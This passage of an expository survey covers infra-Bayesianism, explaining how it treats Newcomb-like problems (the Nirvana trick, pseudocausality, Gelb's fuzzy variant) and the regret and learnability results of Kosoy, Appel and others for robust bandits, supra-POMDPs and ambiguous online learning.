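For general infradistributions, many of these results still exist only in forum posts, including the duality theorem, the update rule with offsets, the analogue of Bayes' theorem for mixtures and Appel's domain theory. Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers against starting with the 2020 sequence, which they say "uses obsolete notation", though they note that it contains some results not covered anywhere else. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which sticks to credal sets for simplicity and so doesn't need a-measures. Gelb has reworked some of the old proofs in the newer notation. For example, the proof section to *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* gives a more detailed proof of a proposition from the original sequence.

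Even Kosoy is unsure how much depends on the older material. Kosoy has questioned whether the theory needed a good update rule and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice. An agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and follows it never has to update. Kosoy's early results on learning pointed towards affine infradistributions, a class even narrower than the crisp ones, while the work on agents as physical parts of the world seemed to work better with a class that isn't crisp.

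## Tests on Newcomb-like decision problems

Choosing a complete policy in advance matters most when someone else can predict that policy. Decision theorists have devised puzzles about such predictors, and from the start Appel and Kosoy wanted infra-Bayesianism to handle them.

An environment is usually defined as taking only the history and the agent's next action, but a predictor can also respond to what the agent would do in other situations. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Two agents can therefore both see tails and do the same thing but receive different amounts, because they would have acted differently after heads. No rule that depends only on histories and actions can produce this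 result. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) therefore defines a Newcombian problem as a rule that takes the agent's whole policy and the observations so far, and gives a probability distribution over the next observation.

### What causal and evidential decision theory advise

In Newcomb's problem, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor called Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

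In causal decision theory, the value of an action depends on what it causes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in box B. If box B is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it, an account of preference that Richard Jeffrey gave in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that one-boxes can expect $1,000,000 and one that two-boxes can expect $1,000. In the chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey describes the problem as one in which people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions they would promote or prevent if they could.

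Philosophers have never settled which answer is right. Gelb calls a policy optimal if it has the best expected result when Omega predicts it correctly, and by this standard the agent should one-box.

The same standard counts against evidential decision theory in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But an owner who always pays gets the letter 99% of the time and has termites the other 1%, and so loses $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 on average, while one who always refuses loses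 $10,000 on average. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove termites.

Both theories fail counterfactual mugging by this standard. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so both refuse. But a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

### The Nirvana trick

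Infra-Bayesianism encodes a Newcomb-like problem as a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that Omega might have predicted. In each environment, Omega acts on that prediction whatever the agent then does. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, so Murphy chooses the prediction.

Maximin alone isn't enough to get the intended answer, which is to one-box. If the agent one-boxes, Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega predicted two-boxing, and the agent gets an empty box. Two-boxing guarantees at least the $1,000 in box A, so a maximin agent would take both boxes.

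The remedy is to add a rule that if the agent ever acts contrary to the prediction, the history ends in Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with infinite reward. The possible results in Newcomb's problem are then as follows:

| Agent's choice | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

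Murphy minimizes the reward, so it avoids both infinite entries. That leaves only the correct predictions, and the agent one-boxes.

The Nirvana trick also works for the other two puzzles. In the blackmail problem, if Murphy wrongly predicts that an owner who refuses will pay, the letter arrives 99% of the time, the owner refuses, and the history ends in Nirvana. If Murphy wrongly predicts that an owner who pays will refuse, the letter arrives only 1% of the time, but even a 1% chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly in both cases, and the agent refuses because refusing loses $10,000 on average, while paying loses $10,990. In counterfactual mugging, any wrong prediction leads to Nirvana if the coin lands heads, so Murphy must again predict correctly. The agent is guaranteed an average of $4,950 if it pays and $0 if it refuses, so it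 pays. Because the update rule includes offsets, the agent keeps to this plan after it sees heads.

The trick doesn't work with randomised policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing would contradict either prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Appel's *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (2020) therefore allows only deterministic policies.

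Infinite rewards also complicate the mathematics. Appel noted that Nirvana could instead give the highest ordinary reward in every later round, which is cleaner and fits learning theory better. But a finite reward may fail to deter Murphy if the agent is very unlikely to expose the wrong prediction or can do so only in the distant future.

### When the agent cannot expose a wrong prediction

The Nirvana trick fails in transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only box B when it sees that box B is full.

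The agent now has four policies, because it can choose differently on seeing an empty box and a full one. Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) works through every pairing of a policy with a prediction, using smaller sums. With the amounts used here, the results are:

| On empty / on full | Payoff if Omega predicts correctly | Prediction Murphy chooses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
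| One-box / one-box | $1,000,000 | One-box / two-box | $0 |
| One-box / two-box | $0 | One-box / two-box | $0 |
| Two-box / one-box | $1,000,000 | Two-box / two-box | $1,000 |
| Two-box / two-box | $1,000 | Two-box / two-box | $1,000 |

The agent in the third row would one-box on seeing a full box. Murphy has Omega predict that it would two-box, so Omega leaves box B empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. It would have contradicted the prediction only on seeing a full box, which never happens, so it never reaches Nirvana. Maximin therefore ranks this policy equal to always two-boxing, although a real Omega would pay this agent $1,000,000 and one that always two-boxes $1,000.

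Pseudocausality rules out such cases. In Gelb's definition, a Newcombian problem satisfies this condition if it has an optimal policy π\* such that another policy is also optimal whenever it can lead only to histories in which the agent acts as π\* would. Transparent Newcomb fails because neither of its optimal policies meets this requirement. The optimal policy in the third row takes both boxes on seeing an empty box. Always two-boxing leads only to histories in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both, as that policy would, but always two-boxing is not optimal. The other optimal policy, always one-boxing, fails in the same way when compared with the policy in the second row.

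The original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. So is another transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy there is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, which earns $1,001,000. A prediction could hurt the agent only if it led Omega to leave the box empty, expecting the agent to two-box. The agent would immediately prove that prediction false by one-boxing, so Murphy can't use it. Letting the agent see into the box therefore doesn't cause the failure.

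Larsen treats pseudocausality as a fairness condition. Some such condition is needed to decide which problems count against a theory, because anyone can invent a problem that punishes a particular one. But transparent Newcomb doesn't single out any decision theory, since it pays every agent that would one-box on seeing a full box, however the agent reached that decision. The better defence is that the failure depends on a perfect predictor. If Omega has any nonzero probability of error, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box and exposing the wrong prediction. When the reward in Nirvana is infinite, that chance is enough to make Murphy predict correctly.

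Appel also found ways to keep the predictor perfect. One is to let a coin occasionally reverse the agent's intended action, where Omega knows how the coin will land. Another is to give Nirvana an infinitesimal probability and have Murphy avoid it even then. A third drops sets of environments and instead specifies, for each policy, which distributions over histories may follow. Appel calls such a hypothesis acausal. In transparent Newcomb, an acausal hypothesis can assign a full box to each policy that would one-box on seeing a full box, which restores the guarantee of $1,000,000.

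### Missing probability in place of infinite reward

Gelb replaces Nirvana with missing probability. A contribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to at most 1. Any shortfall is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an agent doing something that a perfect predictor said it would not do. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that includes the one giving zero to every outcome, along with any contribution that lies below a member of the set. Gelb calls the resulting theory fuzzy because a probability distribution can belong to a supracontribution to a degree, which is the largest number p for which the set contains the distribution multiplied by p.

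Gelb measures results as losses from 0 to 1, and Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible result. This makes contributions a special case of a-measures, because if reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution with total probability λ is worth λ times the expected reward plus an offset of 1 − λ. The reward for exposing a wrong prediction is now finite and follows from how the theory treats missing probability.

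The model is a decision process whose hidden state records Omega's prediction and the observations so far. At the start of each round, Murphy may choose any prediction. As long as the agent's actions match the prediction, the next observation follows the rules of the original problem. If an action doesn't match, that branch loses all its probability.

When the reward for a contradiction is finite, Murphy sometimes favors the correct prediction only narrowly. In counterfactual mugging, a contradiction is worth $10,000, the same as the best outcome. If Murphy has Omega predict that a paying agent would refuse, the agent gets the equivalent of $10,000 after heads and nothing after tails, an average of $5,000. The correct prediction gives an average of $4,950, only $50 less, so Murphy still chooses it.

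In a noisy version of transparent Newcomb, Omega fills the box 1% of the time even when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. In a single round, always two-boxing and the better policy of two-boxing only on an empty box both guarantee an average of $11,000. The better policy guarantees more over many rounds, because each wrong prediction has a 1% chance of being exposed and a single exposure cancels the loss for the whole game. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Murphy does best to predict wrongly in about a hundred of them. The better policy then guarantees about $964,000 per round, while always two-boxing still guarantees only $11,000.

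If Omega errs only once in a million rounds, Murphy can tolerate about a million wrong predictions. So although a nearly perfect predictor satisfies pseudocausality, it is still a problem for the finite version in practice.

Gelb proves that this process works in general for pseudocausal problems repeated over many rounds, with a discount factor γ that determines the weight given to later rounds. As γ approaches 1, the smallest loss the agent can guarantee in the model approaches the smallest loss in the original problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the original problem.

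The proof has two parts. Murphy can always predict correctly, so the agent's guarantee can't be better than the best result in the original problem. For the other direction, suppose the agent plays π\* in every round. Pseudocausality ensures that any wrong prediction that makes π\* do worse also has some chance of being exposed as wrong. There are finitely many predictions, so some α below 1 bounds the share of the probability that survives each harmful one, and at most α^m is left after m of them. A few harmful predictions therefore hardly affect the average, and many leave almost no probability and so almost no loss.

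This planning theorem identifies the best policies for an agent that already knows the law. It gives no guarantee for a problem that the agent faces only once.

### Updateless decision theory and the evidential objection

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before any observations, and sticks to it whatever it then observes. It pays in counterfactual mugging, refuses the blackmailer, and one-boxes when it sees that the transparent box is full. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* presents infra-Bayesianism as leading naturally to an implementation of UDT. Appel was a little more cautious in a comment on *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, describing the results as "capturing most of UDT".

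The two theories agree on pseudocausal problems, though if Nirvana's reward is finite, this may hold only over enough rounds. For perfect predictors that violate pseudocausality, infra-Bayesianism needs one of Appel's repairs. To prove that an optimal policy exists, Appel also required that policy changes in the very distant future have little effect on the present. This condition allows Omega to fill the box today if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds. It does not allow Omega to require one-boxing forever, because then a single change in the remote future would empty the box today.

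Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that preserves the original plan, and it can express ignorance about everything else in the world. A commenter on Larsen's post asked why not combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory instead. The main reply was that a Bayesian agent would still need realizability. Gelb compares infra-Bayesianism to functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, and argues that infra-Bayesianism has the advantage of being defined well enough to run as code in a learning agent.

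Another of Larsen's readers objected that the encoding looks like evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong, and that the Nirvana trick only disguises an ordinary assignment of probabilities. Larsen agreed that the two approaches coincide in Newcomb's problem but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent that has seen heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay, because it no longer considers the branch on which the coin landed tails. Larsen added that the infra-Bayesian agent has a set of possible worlds and assigns no probabilities to them.

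This answers the objection as stated, but the objection can be made stronger. Consider an agent that applies evidential reasoning to whole policies before the coin lands, still with zero credence in wrong predictions. It would pay in counterfactual mugging and refuse the blackmailer, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. It would also earn the million in transparent Newcomb, where the basic Nirvana trick fails. So on these puzzles alone, the encoding has no advantage over evidential reasoning about policies. Its advantage has to come from what the agent can do without a full model of the world.

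### From a verdict to a learner

The puzzles test whether the theory can give the verdicts its designers had already chosen. The theory can fail this test, as it does in transparent Newcomb, but passing is weaker evidence once acausal hypotheses are allowed, because these can assign almost any outcomes to any policy. The verdicts are also not evidence for assuming the worst case (maximin) rather than the best, because an agent that assumed the best case and treated a wrong prediction as infinitely bad would make the same choices in all the pseudocausal puzzles.

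The results also don't show whether an agent would learn the encoding. Gelb says that an agent must converge to one-boxing to achieve low regret if its hypotheses include the model of Newcomb's problem. Someone still has to include that model and show that the whole class of hypotheses is learnable. Newcomb's problem is also an easy case. Gelb notes that its encoding is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. A classical learner that treated the payoff as a response to its action could therefore learn to one-box from repeated play. Programmers have since simulated the problem, but success in such a simulation doesn't by itself show that sets of probabilities are needed.

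In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that two-boxes forever has no regret, because $1,000 is the most that any policy can guarantee under the model. Yet a different policy would have earned the agent $1,000,000 in every round.

Gelb's model is also hard to compute with, because it has a separate state for every combination of a predicted policy and a sequence of observations. With two actions, two possible observations and ten decisions per round, the agent may have to act after any of 1,023 observation sequences, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. A program could list the states for a puzzle with one or two decisions, but not for this one. The theorem doesn't provide an algorithm that avoids listing them.

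## Theorems about how much data learning needs

Gelb's planning theorem applies to an agent that already knows the law. Otherwise, the agent has to learn the law, and whether it can do so depends on the class of laws it starts with.

### What it means to learn a class of laws

Suppose an agent acts for T rounds and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. The regret formula for robust bandits also applies to any law. V\* is then the highest average reward per round that a policy can guarantee under that law, and Murphy keeps the agent's total reward as low as the law allows. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each T, whose regret divided by T approaches 0 under every law in the class as T grows. The policies can't depend on which law is true. Another version of the definition uses infinitely many rounds and a discount factor that approaches 1.

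An agent with a prior learns every learnable countable class if the prior gives each hypothesis a positive probability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states this result for ordinary environments, and it also holds for laws. The policy optimal for the prior has no more prior-weighted regret than the policies that learn the class, so its weighted regret per round also approaches 0. The regret under a single law is at most the weighted regret divided by that law's prior probability. For example, if a law has probability 1% and the weighted regret is 0.0001 per round, the regret under that law is at most 0.01 per round.

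The prior therefore affects how fast the agent learns a law, but not whether it does. Computing the optimal policy for a prior is usually intractable, so theorists prove most regret bounds for other learners.

### A proof for finitely many arms

The simplest learnable classes consist of robust bandits with finitely many arms. On most rounds, the learner plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. On rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it explores by playing the next arm in a fixed rotation. It explores about √T times in T rounds, so it spends a shrinking share of rounds exploring.

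In an ordinary bandit, this rule works because each arm's average converges to its true mean. In a robust bandit, Murphy can keep changing the probabilities within each credal set, so the averages may never converge and the proof needs one more step.

Let B be the arm with the highest lower expectation, V\*. Whatever Murphy does, each play of B has an expected reward of at least V\*. The learner keeps returning to B, so by a version of the law of large numbers, for any small ε, B's average almost certainly stays above V\* − ε from some round T₀ onwards. Now consider the last round on which the learner chose a given arm for having the highest average. If that round was T₀ or later, the arm's average was then at least as high as B's, and so at least V\* − ε. The learner played the arm on that round and has since played it only on exploratory rounds.

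With K arms, the total regret is therefore at most about εT + T₀ + K + √T. As T grows, the bound on average regret per round approaches ε, which can be as small as we like. T₀ depends on ε and K but not on the law, so the same learner works for every robust bandit with K arms.

For example, take the earlier arms A and B, with ranges [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. Murphy lets A succeed 70% of the time for 1,000 plays and 30% of the time after that, while holding B at 40%. A's average stays above 0.4 for another 3,000 plays, and during that time the learner gets an average reward of 0.3 per play when B would have given 0.4. But its total from A is 700 + 900 = 1,600, an average of exactly 0.4 over the 4,000 plays, because Murphy can keep A's average above 0.4 only by first letting A succeed more than 40% of the time.

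### Traps

No learner can succeed if a single early mistake is irreversible. Suppose that in one environment, going left in the first round earns the agent 1 in every later round, and going right earns it 0 forever. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. If a policy goes left with probability p, its long-run regret per round is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however large T is, so even this class of two hypotheses is not learnable.

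An ordinary environment is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so the same problem arises in infra-Bayesianism. A designer could make the class learnable by replacing the two hypotheses with a single law that allows either environment, but the agent would be no better off. For an agent that cannot randomise, this law guarantees almost nothing, so the agent has almost no regret whichever choice it makes.

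*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a big open question for both theories, which infra-Bayesianism is not meant to answer. The paper's rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes does too much damage under any hypothesis in the class.

### Worlds with a hidden state

Many environments lie between bandits, where actions have no lasting effects, and traps, where the effects last forever. A common model for these environments is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a set of hidden states, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. A crisp infra-POMDP replaces each distribution over the next state with a credal set of distributions, and Murphy picks one from the set at every step.

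A POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that eventually gets from the first to the second with probability 1. Classes of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states are learnable. A law is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy picks, and any countable class of finite-state communicating laws is also learnable.

For a finite class, a learner can start with the law that has the highest guaranteed value and follow the best policy for it. If the rewards stay below that value, the learner takes some random actions and tries the policy again, because its earlier behaviour may have left the world in a bad state. The communicating property makes it likely that one of many attempts will start from a good state. After enough failures, the learner moves on to the law with the next highest value. It is very unlikely to abandon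 the true law, and if it never abandons a law, its rewards have been at least that law's guaranteed value. The learner can therefore get the rewards that the true law guarantees without identifying that law. For a countably infinite class, it can start with a few laws and add the others slowly.

Gelb, who counts losses instead of rewards, calls these laws crisp supra-POMDPs, or crisp supra-MDPs if the agent can see the state. Gelb's *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* (2025) shows how they can simplify a complicated model. Its first example is a local population of Sumatran tigers. A full model would have a state for every possible number of tigers. Suppose the population's chance of surviving the year depends on this number, but is always between 0.9 and 1 with patrols and between 0.5 and 0.95 without them. A model with only these ranges and two states, extinct and extant, is much smaller,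 and any guarantee it gives also holds in the full model.

If the horizon is finite, the agent can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the end. Suppose each year that begins with living tigers is worth 1 and patrols cost 0.2 a year. In the final year, patrols aren't worth the cost. In the year before, patrolling guarantees 1 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.7 over the last two years, while not patrolling guarantees 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent should patrol.

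The agent already knows the ranges, so this calculation is planning. It works even if extinction is permanent. But permanent extinction would be a trap for an agent that still had to learn which measures protect tigers. If conservationists can always reintroduce tigers, the process is communicating and the learnability theorem applies.

Gelb also shows that crisp supra-POMDPs are equivalent to crisp laws for environments that respond only to the agent's actions, because the hidden state can record the whole history. So the real restrictions in the learnability theorem are that the number of states is finite and that the agent can always recover.

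### Infinitely many arms

Learnability doesn't determine how long learning takes. In adversarial bandits, where rewards may change arbitrarily, existing algorithms have regret of order √(KT) for K arms and T rounds. This bound is of little use if K is very large or infinite. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2024), proves bounds that don't depend on K.

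One of the thesis's examples is a city setting its traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema are both fixed but unknown. The split between the two destinations can change every day with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The reward is the negative of the drivers' total waiting time.

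An ordinary bandit model fails here because the division of trips has no fixed distribution. An adversarial model would work only if the rewards varied in some regular way with the settings of the lights, but a small change in the settings might abruptly alter what drivers do. Kosoy's approach treats the two fixed numbers as the hypothesis and lets Murphy divide the trips.

More generally, each hypothesis in Kosoy's setting requires the expected outcome to satisfy certain linear equations that depend on the arm. The learner observes the whole outcome, such as the traffic on every road, not just the reward.

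The learner keeps a set of hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly plays the best arm for that hypothesis. As long as the hypothesis allows the average outcome, the learner earns at least the guaranteed value. That value is at least V\*, because the true hypothesis is also in the set, so the learner has no regret. If the selected hypothesis does not allow the average outcome, the learner can discard every hypothesis that doesn't fit.

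To limit the number of times this can happen, the learner cuts the remaining set only when the cut would shrink it by a large factor in some direction. If the hypotheses form a space of dimension Z, the factor is about 2(Z + 1). Each cut removes at least 1/e² of the set's volume, or about 13.5%. After roughly Z² cuts, the set is thin enough in every relevant direction that the remaining mistakes have little effect.

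Kosoy's bound on the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow like √T, is

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

where W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the outcome. R and S describe the geometry of the problem. R measures how much a small error in the average outcome can be magnified into an error about the hypothesis.

S, which Kosoy calls a sine, depends on the angle at which the plane of outcomes that satisfy the equations meets the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If that angle is very small, an average outcome can be very close to the plane and still be far from every possible outcome on it. For example, if the possible outcomes form a ball of radius 1 and the plane passes through its centre, S is 1. If the plane is 0.99 from the centre, the thesis's lower limit on S falls to about 0.14. If the plane only touches the ball,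 S is 0.

These quantities are often moderate. In another of the thesis's examples, a doctor treats a patient with three symptoms. Two follow formulas with unknown constants, and the third is unpredictable. Here S is 1 and R is at most 12.

Kosoy also proved that no bound expressed in these terms can leave out Z, R or S. In the worst cases, regret must grow at least as fast as Z and the cube root of R. It must also grow almost as fast as the square root of 1/S, if not faster. These powers are lower than those in the upper bound, so the true dependence is unknown. Nobody knows whether W has to appear.

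The restriction to equations also matters, because without it even low-dimensional laws can be very slow to learn. Suppose each hypothesis instead confines the expected outcome, a point in a ball, to one side of an unknown plane. With D dimensions, Kosoy's lower bound on the regret is of order T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101. With an exponent of 0.98, halving the average regret takes 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many rounds.

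Regret can also grow much more slowly than √T. Suppose that whenever an arm is best under a false hypothesis but not under the true one, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least some distance g apart. Playing such an arm then soon reveals that the hypothesis is false, and regret grows only like the logarithm of T. Kosoy applied this to a repeated game in which the learner doesn't know the payoffs and its opponent tries to minimise them. The bound has a factor of (mn)^(17/3), where m and n are the numbers of moves the two players have. With three moves each, this factor is already about 255,000, so the logarithmic bound becomes useful only in very long games.

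### A general measure of difficulty

Kosoy's thesis analyses one family of problems. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a more general tool for ordinary hypotheses, the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how much regret a learner may have to incur in a round from which it learns very little.

Suppose the learner has an estimate M̄ of how outcomes depend on actions, and draws its action from a distribution p. It chooses p to minimize its worst-case regret over the hypotheses M that it would find hard to distinguish from M̄ while using p. If this worst-case regret is small, then in every round the learner either does well or gains information.

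The measure of similarity is the Hellinger distance. For two distributions μ and ν on a finite set, its square is half the sum of (√μ(x) − √ν(x))² over all outcomes x. For coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the squared distance is about 0.005, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.005 = 200 flips.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adapted the coefficient to credal sets. It first changed the distance, defining the distance from one set to another as the largest distance from any member of the first to the nearest member of the second. Suppose the learner estimates that a coin's probability of heads lies in [0.4, 0.5], and a hypothesis allows [0.3, 0.7]. Everything the learner expects is compatible with the hypothesis, so the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis should be 0 even though the sets are different, and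 under this definition it is.

They also compare the value V_M that a hypothesis M guarantees with the reward f(a) that the learner's estimate predicts for action a, because the actual environment may be kinder than the worst case. Finally, they replace the sharp boundary between similar and dissimilar hypotheses with a gradual one, by letting the opponent choose a weight μ for each hypothesis, with a total weight of at most 1. The resulting fuzzy coefficient is

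dec(ε) = min over p, max over μ of E[V_M − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²,

where E averages over actions drawn from p and sums over hypotheses weighted by μ, D is the one-way distance, and M̄ is the estimate that makes the result largest. If a hypothesis has a squared distance of 2ε² from the estimate, the opponent can still use it at half weight.

The learner also needs a way to form estimates. Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. When the odds fall outside what the true hypothesis allows, its bettor makes a profit on average. That bettor's wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the errors can't continue for long. With N hypotheses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the expected squared distances over all rounds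 is at most ln(2N/δ). For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 19, however many rounds there are.

A learner that is accurate in this sense can still overestimate its reward. Suppose the true law guarantees that an arm gives at least 0.7 on average, the arm actually gives 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is compatible with the law, so the bettor for the true hypothesis makes no profit, yet the learner overestimates its reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market's prediction of the reward is too high. This limits the total overestimate to the order of √T.

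Together, these pieces give an upper bound on the regret of about 2T × dec(ε), plus the total overestimate and a small term for the probability of failure. Here ε² is the bound on the market's total error divided by T. Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on the regret of any learner. The table compares the two bounds, without the regret from estimation, for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink.

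| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger than it is for ordinary hypotheses. In the second row, over a million rounds, the upper bound is of order 32,000 and the lower bound is of order 1,000. Together, the two bounds are still enough to determine when regret can be bounded by T raised to a fixed power below 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner has a good enough estimator, but impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

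For Kosoy's linear bandits with finitely many outcomes, the new method reduces the dependence on the dimension from Z² to Z, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits, but the R/S factor remains.

The method also covers reinforcement learning in which Murphy chooses the transitions between states. Each episode is one round, its policy is the arm, and its sequence of states and rewards is the outcome. With n states, k actions and h steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order h√(n³kT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, by Yi Tian and colleagues, was of order h²(nkT²)^(1/3), where one factor of h comes from allowing larger total rewards. After adjusting for this, the new bound is lower only when T is greater than about n⁷k, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

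The class of all such laws is infinite-dimensional, so Appel and Kosoy couldn't estimate it directly. They replaced each law with a simpler one that includes a recommended action for each state and step, guarantees just enough about the result of that action, and allows anything to happen after any other action. If the original law is true, so is the simpler one, and low regret under the simpler law implies low regret under the original. The learner can therefore ignore everything about the world that it doesn't need for a good guarantee, which a learner with complete hypotheses can't do.

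### Predicting sets of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied partial hypotheses without rewards or probabilities. In each round, the learner sees an instance x and predicts a set of labels, and then it sees the actual label y. A hypothesis h gives a set h(x) of allowed labels for each instance. The prediction α is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x),

where h\* is the true hypothesis. So the prediction must include the actual label but may not include any label that the true hypothesis rules out.

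One application is compressing a file of computer code. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next symbol has to be another equals sign. After "2==", the programmer could write many things, including a digit or a variable name. A good learner should discover the syntax without having to predict the programmer's choices.

When every hypothesis gives a single label, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that when each hypothesis gives a set of labels, this number must stay below a fixed limit, grow roughly like √N, or equal N.

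A simple class shows where √N comes from. The labels are 0 and 1. One instance, unknown to the learner, always has the label 1, and every other instance may have either label each time it appears. If the learner predicts {0, 1} on the unknown instance, the prediction is a mistake because it is too vague. If it predicts {1} on another instance and the label is 0, the prediction is a mistake because it is too confident.

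Suppose the learner predicts {0, 1} the first 100 times it sees an instance. After that, it predicts {1} if every label so far on that instance has been 1, and {0, 1} otherwise. Its predictions are too vague at most 100 times, all on the secret instance. Each overconfident mistake requires more than 100 appearances of the same instance and happens only once per instance, so there are fewer than 100 in 10,000 rounds. The two kinds of mistake total fewer than 200, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

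Ambiguity can also lead to more mistakes when the class of hypotheses is finite. With 1,024 ordinary hypotheses, a learner can follow the majority and make at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses, it may make as many as 1,023, because an observation compatible with an ambiguous hypothesis never eliminates it, even if a more precise hypothesis is true.

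The same three cases occur in an older problem called apple tasting, where the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. The name comes from the fact that someone finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem corresponds to an ambiguous one with the same worst-case number of mistakes. In both problems, the learner may have to risk a mistake to get information.

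All of these results assume that one of the ambiguous hypotheses is true. Kosoy reports that early attempts to remove this assumption suggest the classical methods do not work.

### Why this regret is easier to keep low

Infra-Bayesian regret compares the learner with V\*. Research on adversarial bandits usually compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight, and an agnostic guarantee compares it with the best policy in some class.

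In a bandit problem, a learner with low regret in hindsight also has low infra-Bayesian regret. This is because the arm with the highest lower expectation would have earned at least V\* per round on average, and the best arm in hindsight would have earned at least as much as that arm. A learner with low infra-Bayesian regret does not necessarily have low regret in hindsight.

The two standards can give very different results. Suppose each episode consists of 30 choices between left and right, and the law allows any reward at the end. Murphy picks a secret sequence and gives a reward of 1 for that sequence and 0 for all others. The best policy in hindsight gets 1 in every episode, but a learner has about a billion sequences to search. Under the infra-Bayesian standard, V\* is 0 because the law also allows Murphy to give 0 every time, so no learner has any regret. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem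 of Tian and colleagues showing that, for some decision processes of this kind, the regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

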